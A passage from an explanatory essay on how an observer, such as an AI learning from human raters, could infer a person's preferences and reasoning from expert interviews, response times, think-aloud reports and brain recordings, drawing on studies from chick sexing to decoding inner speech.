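The baker's standard is harder to learn by watching only the baker. If her customers come to like darker crusts, she will probably change her standard with them, and even a complete record of the loaves she has accepted and rejected doesn't show how. Similarly, what the rater considers an adequate warning may depend on what other pharmacists and patients currently expect. An observer would learn more by also studying the customers, pharmacists and patients. A language model trained on what they write might follow such a change even if nobody could state the new standard.

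The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel the same to the person who has them. The observer therefore can't infer from the rater's inability to explain herself which kind of knowledge is involved.

### Sorting chicks

A skill can seem impossible to explain when much of it just hasn't been put into words. Egg producers need to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching, before they spend money feeding birds that will never lay. Professional sorters handle about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. But *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sorters say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

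People who sort day-old chicks by sex look at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures. Biederman had looked at these pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing any difference between the sexes. Once he and Shiffrar knew where to look, they noticed that the males' beads bulged and the females' were flat or curved inwards. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

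They then tested 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. All of them sorted the 18 pictures, and roughly half then spent about a minute reading a single page of instructions before sorting the pictures again. They read where to find the bead, and that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among novices who received the instructions and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% among those who received none. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72%.

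The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how common each type is would raise the professionals' expected score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. A professional with an ambiguous live chick can also squeeze the bead to see how its shape changes, while the novices hadn't learned to handle a live bird. The result therefore doesn't mean that a minute of reading is worth more than 24 years of practice.

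The novices' mistakes are better evidence of how the professionals decided. Before the novices received the instructions, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the novices now tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. In one picture, the camera angle made a female's inward-curving bead look as if it bulged, and all five professionals called it male. People who rely on shape would be expected to make that mistake, which suggests that shape was a cause of the professionals' decisions and not just a cue that would have worked.

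The professionals probably relied on more than shape. They said they also matched birds to remembered "types", and one counted 45 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar think sorters need these types for rare birds whose beads don't show the usual shape. The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and none remembered seeing simple diagrams of the two shapes during training.

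### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built *expert systems*, programs that reason with rules taken from a specialist, for medicine, chemistry and other fields. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". He thought that a second person could still uncover this knowledge by patiently taking the expert through many specific cases.

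One of his examples is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist and ended up with 55 rules. One rule was, roughly, that if a patient has at least mildly obstructed airways, absorbs gas poorly and has lung volumes above certain limits, there is strong evidence of emphysema. No medical textbook contained these rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity had to match. The engineers needed less than 50 hours with the specialist.

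The specialist was sometimes surprised and frustrated when PUFF's rules led to a wrong diagnosis. If he had been following those rules himself, he would have made the same wrong diagnoses. The engineers kept revising the rules until most of these problems were gone. This made PUFF's answers more like his, but it doesn't show that he used the final rules to reach his own answers.

PUFF was also a favourable case, because the breathing tests already described each patient with a short list of measurements. Interviews for other systems often took months, and experts could leave out the knowledge that mattered most. Some researchers therefore stopped asking experts for rules and asked them only to judge examples. When Michalski and Chilausky compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases, the rules a program had derived from examples did better than the experts' rules.

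### A copy, a description and a description the expert recognises

A program that learns from examples only has to reproduce the expert's verdicts, so no one has to state what the expert knows. Michalski and Chilausky's program happened to produce readable rules, but a neural network produces only a long list of numbers. A network trained on thousands of labelled photographs might sort chicks very well without anyone being able to find the idea of roundness in it. Similarly, no one could say what the mug-shot algorithm had learned until strangers described some of it.

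Even if a program's rule is readable, it may not be the rule the expert uses. Male beads are usually larger as well as rounder, and Biederman and Shiffrar's novices began by treating a prominent bead as a sign of a male. A program trained mostly on typical chicks might also rely on size. Only unusual birds, such as a female with a large but inward-curving bead, would show whether it was using size or shape.

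An observer of an expert could therefore end up with any of these, and each needs its own test:

| What the observer has | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the skill | Compare its verdicts with the expert's on new cases |
| A copy and a description of the skill | Give the description to people without the skill and see if they improve |
| A description the expert recognises | Show it to the expert |

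Biederman and Shiffrar's description passed the test with novices, and Carlson accepted it. But he could have agreed that shape distinguishes the sexes without having relied on it himself. An expert's agreement is fairly weak evidence in any case. People can sincerely accept a plausible but false account of their own behaviour, as research on confabulation shows, and someone who doesn't know how he decides might reject a correct one.

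### AI systems that put expertise into words

Language models can now try to describe what experts do as well as imitate it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used online conversations in which a child makes a mistake, together with the novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

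Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then gave either these steps, the experts' own or no guidance to people with no experience of tutoring maths, who wrote replies to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. (In a separate check, its overall ratings correlated at about 0.7 with those of experienced tutors.)

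| Guidance | Average score compared with the experts' replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| The experts' own steps | 0.43 lower |
| GPT-4o's steps | 0.09 higher |

The advantage of GPT-4o's steps over the experts' was clearest in caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

These results show that GPT-4o wrote better guidance, but not that it explained how the experts respond. An accurate explanation should lead to replies like theirs, yet the replies GPT-4o wrote using its own steps scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies to the same mistakes. Greater consistency could explain some of the gap, as it did when Goldberg's models outperformed the clinicians they were based on. But GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall when it followed general teaching tips, unrelated to these tutors, from two university websites.

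The experts' behaviour did improve the replies. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.28 points higher with steps based on the conversations than with steps it had written without seeing any, and they were more useful than the replies based on the general tips. Cho and colleagues measured the quality of the replies but did not measure whether the experts recognised the steps as their own. A higher score also would not show that an expert had followed those steps.

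For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about specific AI-written answers, turned the interviews into written standards, and built automated judges to apply them. A largely separate group of experts used the same standards to label answers about the news. On political neutrality, their agreement with one another was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). Measured against their consensus, the automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

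This is good evidence that people and machines can apply the standards in much the same way, but weaker evidence about how the senior experts reason when they haven't been given one. The researchers revised the wording when the labellers kept disagreeing, and settled some disputes by majority vote. This is sensible for a shared rulebook, but it can remove the differences that an observer of one particular expert would want to find.

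An expert can also help to write the description. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer developed with the founder of a method for interviewing people about their inner experience. The team turned tacit judgements about good interviewing into criteria that people could inspect and score. They also replayed expert interviews to the AI and compared the strategy it chose at each point with the human interviewer's. Because the founder was involved, this project comes closest to a description the expert recognises, but the evaluation was qualitative, so there is no figure for how often the AI made the same choice.

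### The proof that came afterwards

An expert who can give an excellent reason for an answer may still have reached the answer without it. Irving, who had proposed training AI on people's judgements, gave mathematicians as an example in the podcast interview *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (Clearer Thinking, 2024). He said that they guess their way to a result and then try to write a proof to check it, so the guess produces the result and the proof causes it "not to be thrown away".

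Suppose a student notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and guesses that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². She later finds a proof. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the pattern holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Another day she notices that n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and guesses that it always is. It is prime up to n = 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so she gives up the guess.

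Both guesses came from noticing a pattern in a few examples. The student first believed that the first n odd numbers add up to n² because of that pattern, but she still believes it because of the proof. The proof is a justification that became a causal reason later, when it led her to keep the belief.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that the real causal chain must be the thoughts that led the mathematician to the guess. Irving answered that those thoughts are messy, fast and not in words, and that people afterwards write out their reasoning as if they had thought that way. He hopes that guessing and checking corresponds to a sped-up version of careful reasoning, but said he didn't yet have a theory of how.

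An observer can test whether a reason someone found after reaching a conclusion now helps support it. If the student begins to doubt her result when someone shows her an error in the proof, the proof was supporting her belief. The observer could also tell the rater that the warning in her chosen answer is about a different drug. If she changes her mind, the warning had become a reason for her choice, even if the answer's length had attracted her first. If she keeps her choice and offers a new reason, the warning probably mattered less than she said.

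The observer needs to learn what produces the rater's guesses if it is predicting her first impressions, and how she checks those guesses if it is predicting what she would stand by after careful thought. If she has only a few seconds for each pair of answers, she may never check them.

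## What response times and thinking aloud add

If the rater has only a few seconds for each pair, her click won't show whether she checked her first impression, but her response time, eye movements or thoughts spoken aloud might. These are *process data*, meaning records of how a person reached an answer. They count as behaviour because an outside observer can record them.

Response times and eye movements can distinguish people who make the same choices for different reasons. For example, Ann adds up points for each feature of an answer, while Beth checks for a warning first and often stops there. Both prefer an answer with only a warning to one with none of the features, and also to a polite, sourced answer without a warning. Ann's totals are 4 to 0 in the first case and 4 to 3 in the second, so she will probably hesitate longer over the second. Beth should be equally quick both times,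 and an eye tracker might show that she never looked for a source.

This reasoning assumes that close totals take longer to compare. Without an assumption like this about how long mental steps take, a rival theory could reproduce both the choices and the response times, as Anderson showed in the debate over mental images.

### Strength of preference and caution

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*. A person's running total of evidence starts at zero, leaning neither way. It moves towards the option she favours at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She picks the favoured option if the total reaches a, and the other if it reaches −a. The rate v represents the strength of her preference, and the bound a represents her caution, because a higher bound makes her wait for more evidence.

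*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for noise of a standard size:

- chance of picking the favoured option = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))
- mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The term tanh(av) is just the gap between the chances of picking the two options. For someone who picks her favourite 75% of the time, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Here are two such people:

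| | Strength (v) | Caution (a) | Picks her favourite | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 0.55 | 1 | 75% | 0.9 seconds |
| Irene | 0.275 | 2 | 75% | 3.6 seconds |

The first formula contains only the product av, which is 0.55 for both women, so even unlimited choices couldn't distinguish them. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by each woman's mean time gives v/a, which is about 0.55 for Helen and 0.14 for Irene, so their times do distinguish them. Multiplying v/a by av gives v², and hence v.

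The difference matters when conditions change. If a deadline lowered Irene's caution to 1, she would pick her favourite only 63% of the time. Helen's caution is already 1, so she would still pick hers 75% of the time.

In the model, the drift and the bounds are assumed to stay constant during a decision, and the person is assumed to start without leaning towards either answer. The assumption about the starting point may be false for a rater who tends to pick the second answer. Comparing Helen with Irene also requires assuming that their noise is equally large, because doubling a person's drift, bounds and noise together would change neither her choices nor her response times.

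The formula for time also leaves out reading. Suppose Helen and Irene each spend ten seconds reading before they start to decide, and the observer counts this as decision time. Their estimated strengths become 0.16 and 0.14, so most of the difference between them disappears. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that this extra time is constant and known, although not knowing it made little difference in the paper's tests. For a rater comparing pages of prose, reading may take most of the recorded time and will vary with the length of the answers.

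### Preferences behind inconsistent choices

The drift-diffusion model assumes that the option a person picks more often is the one she prefers, which isn't always true. Suppose a rater sees the same pair of answers 100 times. She prefers the long answer by 1 point 60 times, and the short one by 3 points the other 40 times. She picks the long answer more often, but on average she prefers the short one by 0.6 points.

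Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show how response times can help. Without assumptions about how a person's preferences fluctuate, her choices alone reveal nothing about which option she prefers on average. But people usually decide faster when they feel more strongly. If p is the share of choices that go to the long answer, and F(t) is the share of an option's choices made by time t, then she must prefer the long answer on average (or be indifferent) if

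p × F_long(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_short(t) at every time t

In other words, among the choices she makes within any given time limit, she must pick the long answer at least as often as the short one. The rater in the example would fail this test. If her strong preferences take one second and her mild ones three, then after two seconds she will have picked the short answer 40 times and the long answer not at all. Data from a drift-diffusion process always pass, so an observer who trusts that model loses nothing by using this more cautious test.

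The test depends on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences, but habitual choices can also be fast. If the rater clicks on the second answer without thinking, her speed will look like a strong preference for it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies are a complication. Response times can't show whether she values an answer's position or is making a mistake.

Response times can also help predict choices a person has never faced. Suppose she has never chosen between answers A and B, but has compared each with a third answer, C, 100 times. She picked A over C 80 times and B over C 60 times. The observer compares the time of her 50th fastest pick of A with that of her 50th fastest pick of B. If her preferences fluctuate symmetrically around their average, these times reflect how strongly she prefers each answer to C on average, so the shorter time indicates the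 answer she likes more.

In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this method on two sets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first set and 72% in the second, while no standard method exceeded 60% in the first or 59% in the second. A version that also predicted how often people would choose each option needed a stronger assumption about noise and had no such advantage. The method requires people to make the same choice many times, which raters of AI answers rarely do.

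Response times can be informative outside the laboratory too. According to a conference abstract from the American Economic Association, eBay sellers were quick to accept good offers and reject bad ones, but slow to accept bad offers or reject good ones. The differences were on the order of hours.

### Timing the people who train AI

Timing should help most when preferences are strong. With a bound of 1, someone whose strength is 2 picks her favourite 98% of the time, and someone whose strength is 4 does so 99.97% of the time. Ten choices from each will probably look identical, but the first person takes about 0.48 seconds on average and the second about 0.25. In simulations based on three real datasets, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that adding response times reduced errors in identifying the best option. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust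 Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that choices alone aren't always enough for a trained model to adapt to a new person's preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

Another problem is that companies usually pool choices from many anonymous raters, so the answer with the most votes may not be the one raters prefer on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer B with a strength of 2. The average preference favours B by 0.2, but with a bound of 1, A wins about 54% of the votes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each rater makes only one choice.

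Their proof assumes that all the raters share the same bound, so it doesn't cover raters who differ as Helen and Irene do. The gain was also small when they tested their method on real choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the average preference, their method scored about 0.998 and a method using only choices scored about 0.994. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, though Echenique and colleagues point out that doing so would cost very little.

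Real raters' times have been less helpful so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used response times to rank comparisons by strength of preference. With simulated times, the method matched the standard one's accuracy with 61–83% as much data. With real times from 227 crowdworkers who compared AI answers, it performed poorly. The workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which probably obscured how long they spent deciding. Agreement between raters was a much better sign of preference strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

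A slow or inconsistent rater may also have missed something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better one answer is once someone has taken in everything relevant, β is how much of this difference the rater notices, and η is any default leaning. With no default leaning, a difference of 0.1 that she fully notices gives log-odds of 0.1. So does a difference of 2 of which she notices only a twentieth. Either way she picks the better answer about 52% of the time, but in the second case the other answer might contain a dangerous error about the dose.

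Response times may not show whether she is overlooking most of the evidence or the answers are nearly equal, because evidence builds up slowly in both cases. An observer could find out by pointing to the dose and asking her to choose again.

More detailed recordings don't guarantee better predictions either. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a model that predicted ratings of single answers from the answer's text and the reader's mouse and eye movements. The model explained only about 5% of the variation in those ratings, perhaps because people rarely changed their rating within a session.

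### When to trust thoughts spoken aloud

If the rater thinks aloud as she reads, a microphone can record what she notices. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when such reports are trustworthy. People can reliably report what they are currently paying attention to. Saying it aloud should not change how they think, although putting an image into words may slow them down. But if an investigator asks about something they would not otherwise attend to, such as their motives, they have to work out an answer, which can change how they think and produce a false report.

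The observer should ask the rater to say whatever passes through her mind, rather than explain why she prefers an answer. She might say that the dose looks high, then that this answer at least mentions a doctor. These remarks show what she was considering and in what order. She won't mention a step that has become automatic, because she no longer notices it. If an answer's length sways her automatically, the observer can learn very little from her not mentioning it.

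Ericsson and Simon, like Dennett, treat the remarks as data to explain and don't assume they are true. If someone who has solved a puzzle merely agrees that she broke it into smaller goals, she could be guessing. But if she immediately names a particular goal that fits her other moves, that is hard to explain unless she remembered using it.

Talking can still change the task. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of problem, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, thinking aloud should not have affected how students chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, but it raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy in mental addition by 14 points, presumably because students had to talk while remembering the digits. Anagrams and picture puzzles showed no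 significant change. Only six students contributed to each of these figures, but the results are a good reason to compare people who think aloud with a silent group.

### Five thousand attempts at a number puzzle

Psychologists used to study spoken thoughts from only a handful of people because coding the transcripts by hand took long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, for example, the answer is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4).

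One program transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search, with a point for each set of numbers still available and a line for each operation the player considered. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the attempts because the player said nothing relevant, which left 4,947 attempts by 541 people. At the pace of the two human coders, coding them all would have taken 816 hours. The model took under two hours and cost $74, though its graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than the two coders' graphs agreed with each other.

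Players solved 59% of the problems that didn't require division but only 20% of those that did. A player who fails a division problem might have tried division and made a slip, or might never have thought of it. Wrong answers alone can't distinguish these cases, but the graphs showed that in 47% of the failures, the transcript contained no attempt at division. Some of these players may have considered it silently, but many probably failed because they didn't think of it. A teacher would help them more by suggesting division than by drilling them in arithmetic.

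People thinking aloud took about seven seconds longer on average than 60 people who played without instructions to talk. They solved 49% of the same problems, compared with 53% for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups found the same problems hard, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people approached them. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite an analysis of 94 earlier studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. That is reassuring in general, but researchers still need to check the particular task they are using.

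### Letting a language model write the theory

Spoken thoughts can also guide the search for a theory of how one person chooses. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) studied 72 people who each thought aloud before making 19 choices between gambles. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote short programs to reproduce each person's choices. After each attempt, it received the best program so far and tried to improve it. The researchers ran this search ten times with only the person's choices and ten times with the transcripts as well, keeping the best program from each version.

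The researchers scored the programs on ten choices per person that the language model had not seen. Adding spoken thoughts improved the score for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The researchers also sorted the programs into three main classes. Some combined each gamble's payoffs and probabilities into a value before comparing the gambles, some were built around an explicit comparison of the two values, and some applied if-then rules. For 69.4% of people, the best program was in a different class after the transcripts were added.

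The improvement in fit is promising but modest. The fit improved for 43 people but not for 29. If spoken thoughts made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the significant result depends on the size of the improvements. The search also used the ten test choices to decide which programs to keep. It did so both with and without transcripts, so the comparison may still be fair, but neither score shows how well the programs would predict new choices.

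The 69.4% figure doesn't show that spoken thoughts caused most of the changes in class. With so few choices per person, two searches without any transcripts might often produce programs of different classes, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens. If each search picked one of the three classes at random with equal probability, two-thirds of people would change class, though the real classes may not be equally common.

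Even if the new programs reliably fit better, that would not show that they describe how people think. A score based on choices can favour one program over another only where the two predict different choices, and enough further choices could have revealed that difference without a transcript. Xie and colleagues' results support the claim that spoken thoughts can help a language model find a good predictor when it has only a few choices to work with. The results give less support to their broader conclusion that spoken thoughts help to identify mechanisms that choices alone cannot recover.

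The programs also may not describe how the same people would choose in silence, because everyone in the study thought aloud. Talking had made Russo and colleagues' students better at choosing between gambles.

A stricter test would use evidence that wasn't used to write or select the program. Suppose a program multiplies each payoff by its probability before comparing the gambles. If a person does this, she should take longer over a 37% chance of $43 than over a 50% chance of $40, and her eyes should move between the payoff and the probability of one gamble before turning to the other. If she is equally quick with both and her eyes move only between the payoffs, the program probably doesn't describe how she chooses, even if it predicts her choices well.

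## What direct access to the mind would add

Timing and eye movements can rule out some accounts of how the rater chooses, but they don't directly show the procedure running in her brain. Suppose the observer has white-box access and can follow every cell in her brain as she reads the two ibuprofen answers and clicks. It could then see whether she keeps a running favourite or scores each answer separately, which no number of choices would reveal. It might also find things that never affect her behaviour.

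### Desires that never reach behaviour

Christiano's easy goal inference problem gives the observer a table of everything a person would ever do. One objection is that the table may leave out some of what she wants. Her brain might have "loose wires", faulty connections between the part that wants things and the part that acts. In the extreme case, a creature with two desires is locked inside an unfeeling mechanism that lets one desire move the body but not the other. The table would describe the creature's behaviour perfectly but omit the second desire.

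Most hidden desires, unlike this one, would probably show up somewhere in the full table. Suppose the rater resents people who ask a chatbot about their medicines instead of a pharmacist, and would enjoy seeing them get curt answers. She hides this from the company, but the table includes what she would click if she were sure that nobody could trace it, and what she would tell a friend after a few drinks. The wish would be missing from the table only if it had no effect on her clicks, words or hesitations in any possible situation. A real observer never gets the full table, though, and might find the wish sooner by looking in her brain than by waiting for a situation that reveals it.

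Why should anyone care about a desire that never affects what she does? Unlike the desires people often profess but never pursue, a fully blocked desire isn't easily dismissed as pretence, because she doesn't profess it. A harder question is how anyone could tell that a pattern of brain activity was a desire if it never led to anything. The observer could disable the block and see whether she started choosing curt answers, but it would then be testing a person whose brain it had just altered.

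The American philosopher David Lewis suggested a different basis for the label. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in a register. One calculator is defective, so the same state no longer has its usual effects. Nothing about that calculator on its own would justify reading the state as that number. We would still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state is in calculators of this model. Similarly, Lewis thought, a man might desire fame even though the best interpretation of him in isolation would not mention it, if he is in the state that is the desire for fame in people generally.

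On this view, the observer could identify the rater's blocked wish by finding the same state in other people, in whom it does lead to curt answers. Lewis accepted that such blocked cases have to be exceptional, since a state that never led anyone to seek fame would not be a desire for fame. He also accepted that people's brains, unlike calculators, might differ so much that they have no common state to compare.

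Finding the wish would not show that an AI should satisfy it. If something blocks the wish because the rater disapproves of it, the block may be a better guide to her values than the wish.

### Coinciding causes and silent experiences

Other causes do affect behaviour but always push in the same direction as each other. The rater may choose cautious answers because she cares about patients or because she fears blame. In every comparison the company gives her, the answer that protects the patient also protects her, so her choices can't show which motive is at work. A complete policy would include situations where the two motives conflict, so behaviour could in principle distinguish them. But the company may never be able to create a situation in which she believes that nobody will check.

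A brain recording could help if fear and concern for others produced different activity. But the observer would first have to know which activity goes with which motive, and it could learn that only from situations where the two motives had led to different behaviour, in her or in other people.

Two people might respond identically to everything and still differ in what their lives feel like from the inside. Block's conversation machine, which types his Aunt Bertha's worried words without feeling any worry, is an extreme case. An observer with white-box access could immediately distinguish the machine from the aunt, because the machine searches a list and the aunt has a brain. But the observer would also need a theory of consciousness to say which mechanisms come with experiences, and which experiences those are. Experience matters for learning the rater's values if part of what she wants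 is for her life to feel a certain way.

### What brain recordings can do now

Economists have tried using brain activity to predict choices that people have not yet made. Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, recorded people's neural responses to options while those people weren't choosing. They fitted a model relating these responses to choices, then used it to predict choices about new items and choices made by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

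This could help when an observer has few choices to work with, because the model could predict the rater's preferences between answers she has never compared. But since the model learned what the brain activity meant from choices, it could not show that her real preferences differ from the ones her choices express. If she chooses long answers out of habit, a model trained on her choices will treat the corresponding activity as a sign of preference.

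The most impressive recent results are in decoding words from brain activity. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, roughly the share of words that a decoder gets wrong, and the lowest rates come from electrodes implanted in the brains of paralysed people. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* describes two people who typed by attempting finger movements. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), from Meta, avoids surgery by using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull. Its nine volunteers typed 22,000 sentences on a keyboard. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used implants to decode sentences that people only imagined saying.

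| What the person did | Recording | Training data | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted to type | Implant | As few as 30 sentences | 1.6% (better of two people) |
| Typed | MEG | 10 hours per person | 39% on average |
| Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | Implant | Up to an hour of imagined speech, plus earlier attempts to speak | 14% to 33% (three people) |
| Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | Implant | The same | 26% to 54% (two people) |

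Accuracy varies a great deal from person to person. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts* reports 81% accuracy for the other implant user, while The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports a word error rate of 22% for the best MEG volunteer. Implants can also keep working for a long time. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026), one person with the paralysing disease ALS spoke through an implant for more than eight months with 97.5% of words correct.

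Data from other people's brains also help, much as knowing other pharmacists helps an observer predict the rater. *Text Without Typing* reports that the median word error rate for the MEG volunteers was 66.5% when the system trained on each person alone and 47.8% when it trained on everyone.

Typing is a favourable case for recordings from outside the skull. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (October 2026) gives 88% as the best reported word error rate for whole sentences of speech. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (August 2026) describes a study in which decoders were used to identify which of five words a person was reading silently. They were right 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The useful signal came from the visual cortex at about 150 milliseconds, so the decoders may have detected what the word looked like rather than an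 inner voice saying it.

### Listening to inner speech

Kunz and colleagues' experiments come closest to what an observer of the rater would want, because some of them recorded inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The recordings made while the participant waited to move contained information about all three arrows. They did not when the task used a single arrow, or a drawing of three lines that called for similar movements. The participant was probably silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The signal grew stronger when the researchers asked for a verbal strategy and weaker when they asked for a visual one.

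Two other participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during each count, although it wasn't designed to favour rising numbers. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues also found that imagined speech looks like a weaker version of attempted speech, with a separate component that reflects whether the person is trying to speak. This was true even of a participant who depended on a ventilator and could communicate only by moving the eyes. Someone watching that participant's face would have seen no difference between imagined and attempted speech, so the recording revealed an intention that outward movement did not.

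A perfect inner-speech decoder would give the observer something like a transcript of the rater thinking aloud, without the effort of talking. Like a think-aloud transcript, it would miss any influence she didn't notice, and what she silently told herself about her reasons could still be a confabulation.

A decoder of reasons would also be harder to train than a decoder of words. Researchers usually know which sentence a person is typing or imagining, so they can train a word decoder on recordings paired with the correct answers. No one has a list of the rater's true reasons to pair with recordings of her brain. An experimenter could create some examples by varying length and warnings independently, but the resulting decoder would work on her other choices only if the same reasons produced the same brain activity there.

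### Complete data about a chip

Better recordings of the rater's brain would not necessarily tell the observer how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record every transistor and disable any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

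Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying the effects of damage to it. Jonas and Kording therefore disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two of the games. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was not dedicated to that game, because transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers. Donkey Kong happened to need that operation at start-up, and the other games did not.

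The same thing could happen with the rater. Suppose silencing a small group of cells stopped her from preferring answers with warnings but left her other preferences alone. The observer might label these cells her concern for safety when they actually help her read conditional sentences, which warnings often contain ("if you take blood-pressure drugs, see a doctor first"). The observer would need to test the cells on many other tasks to find out, so white-box access doesn't remove the need for well-chosen questions.

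Other methods went wrong in similar ways. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them had any direct role in setting it. A test of which regions influence which others got some connections right but missed some. For example, it missed the obvious effect of the accumulator, which holds the chip's running results, on the other registers. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it computes.

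Jonas and Kording caution that their result may not carry over to brains, which differ from chips in many ways. They also used only the start-up phase of three games, and they describe their analyses as a naive use of the methods. The result is a criticism of those methods, not a proof that complete physical data are useless. With the same wiring diagram, they could simulate the chip perfectly, and engineers can explain it at every level. But the engineers start with ideas such as "register" and "adder" and know which parts of the chip to apply them to. Jonas and Kording point out that once someone has guessed the right structure, testing the guess is fairly easy. A powerful AI might be very good at guessing. For the rater's brain, the relevant ideas would include "belief" and "preference", and it is less clear what would count as a correct guess.

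### Which part is the preference?

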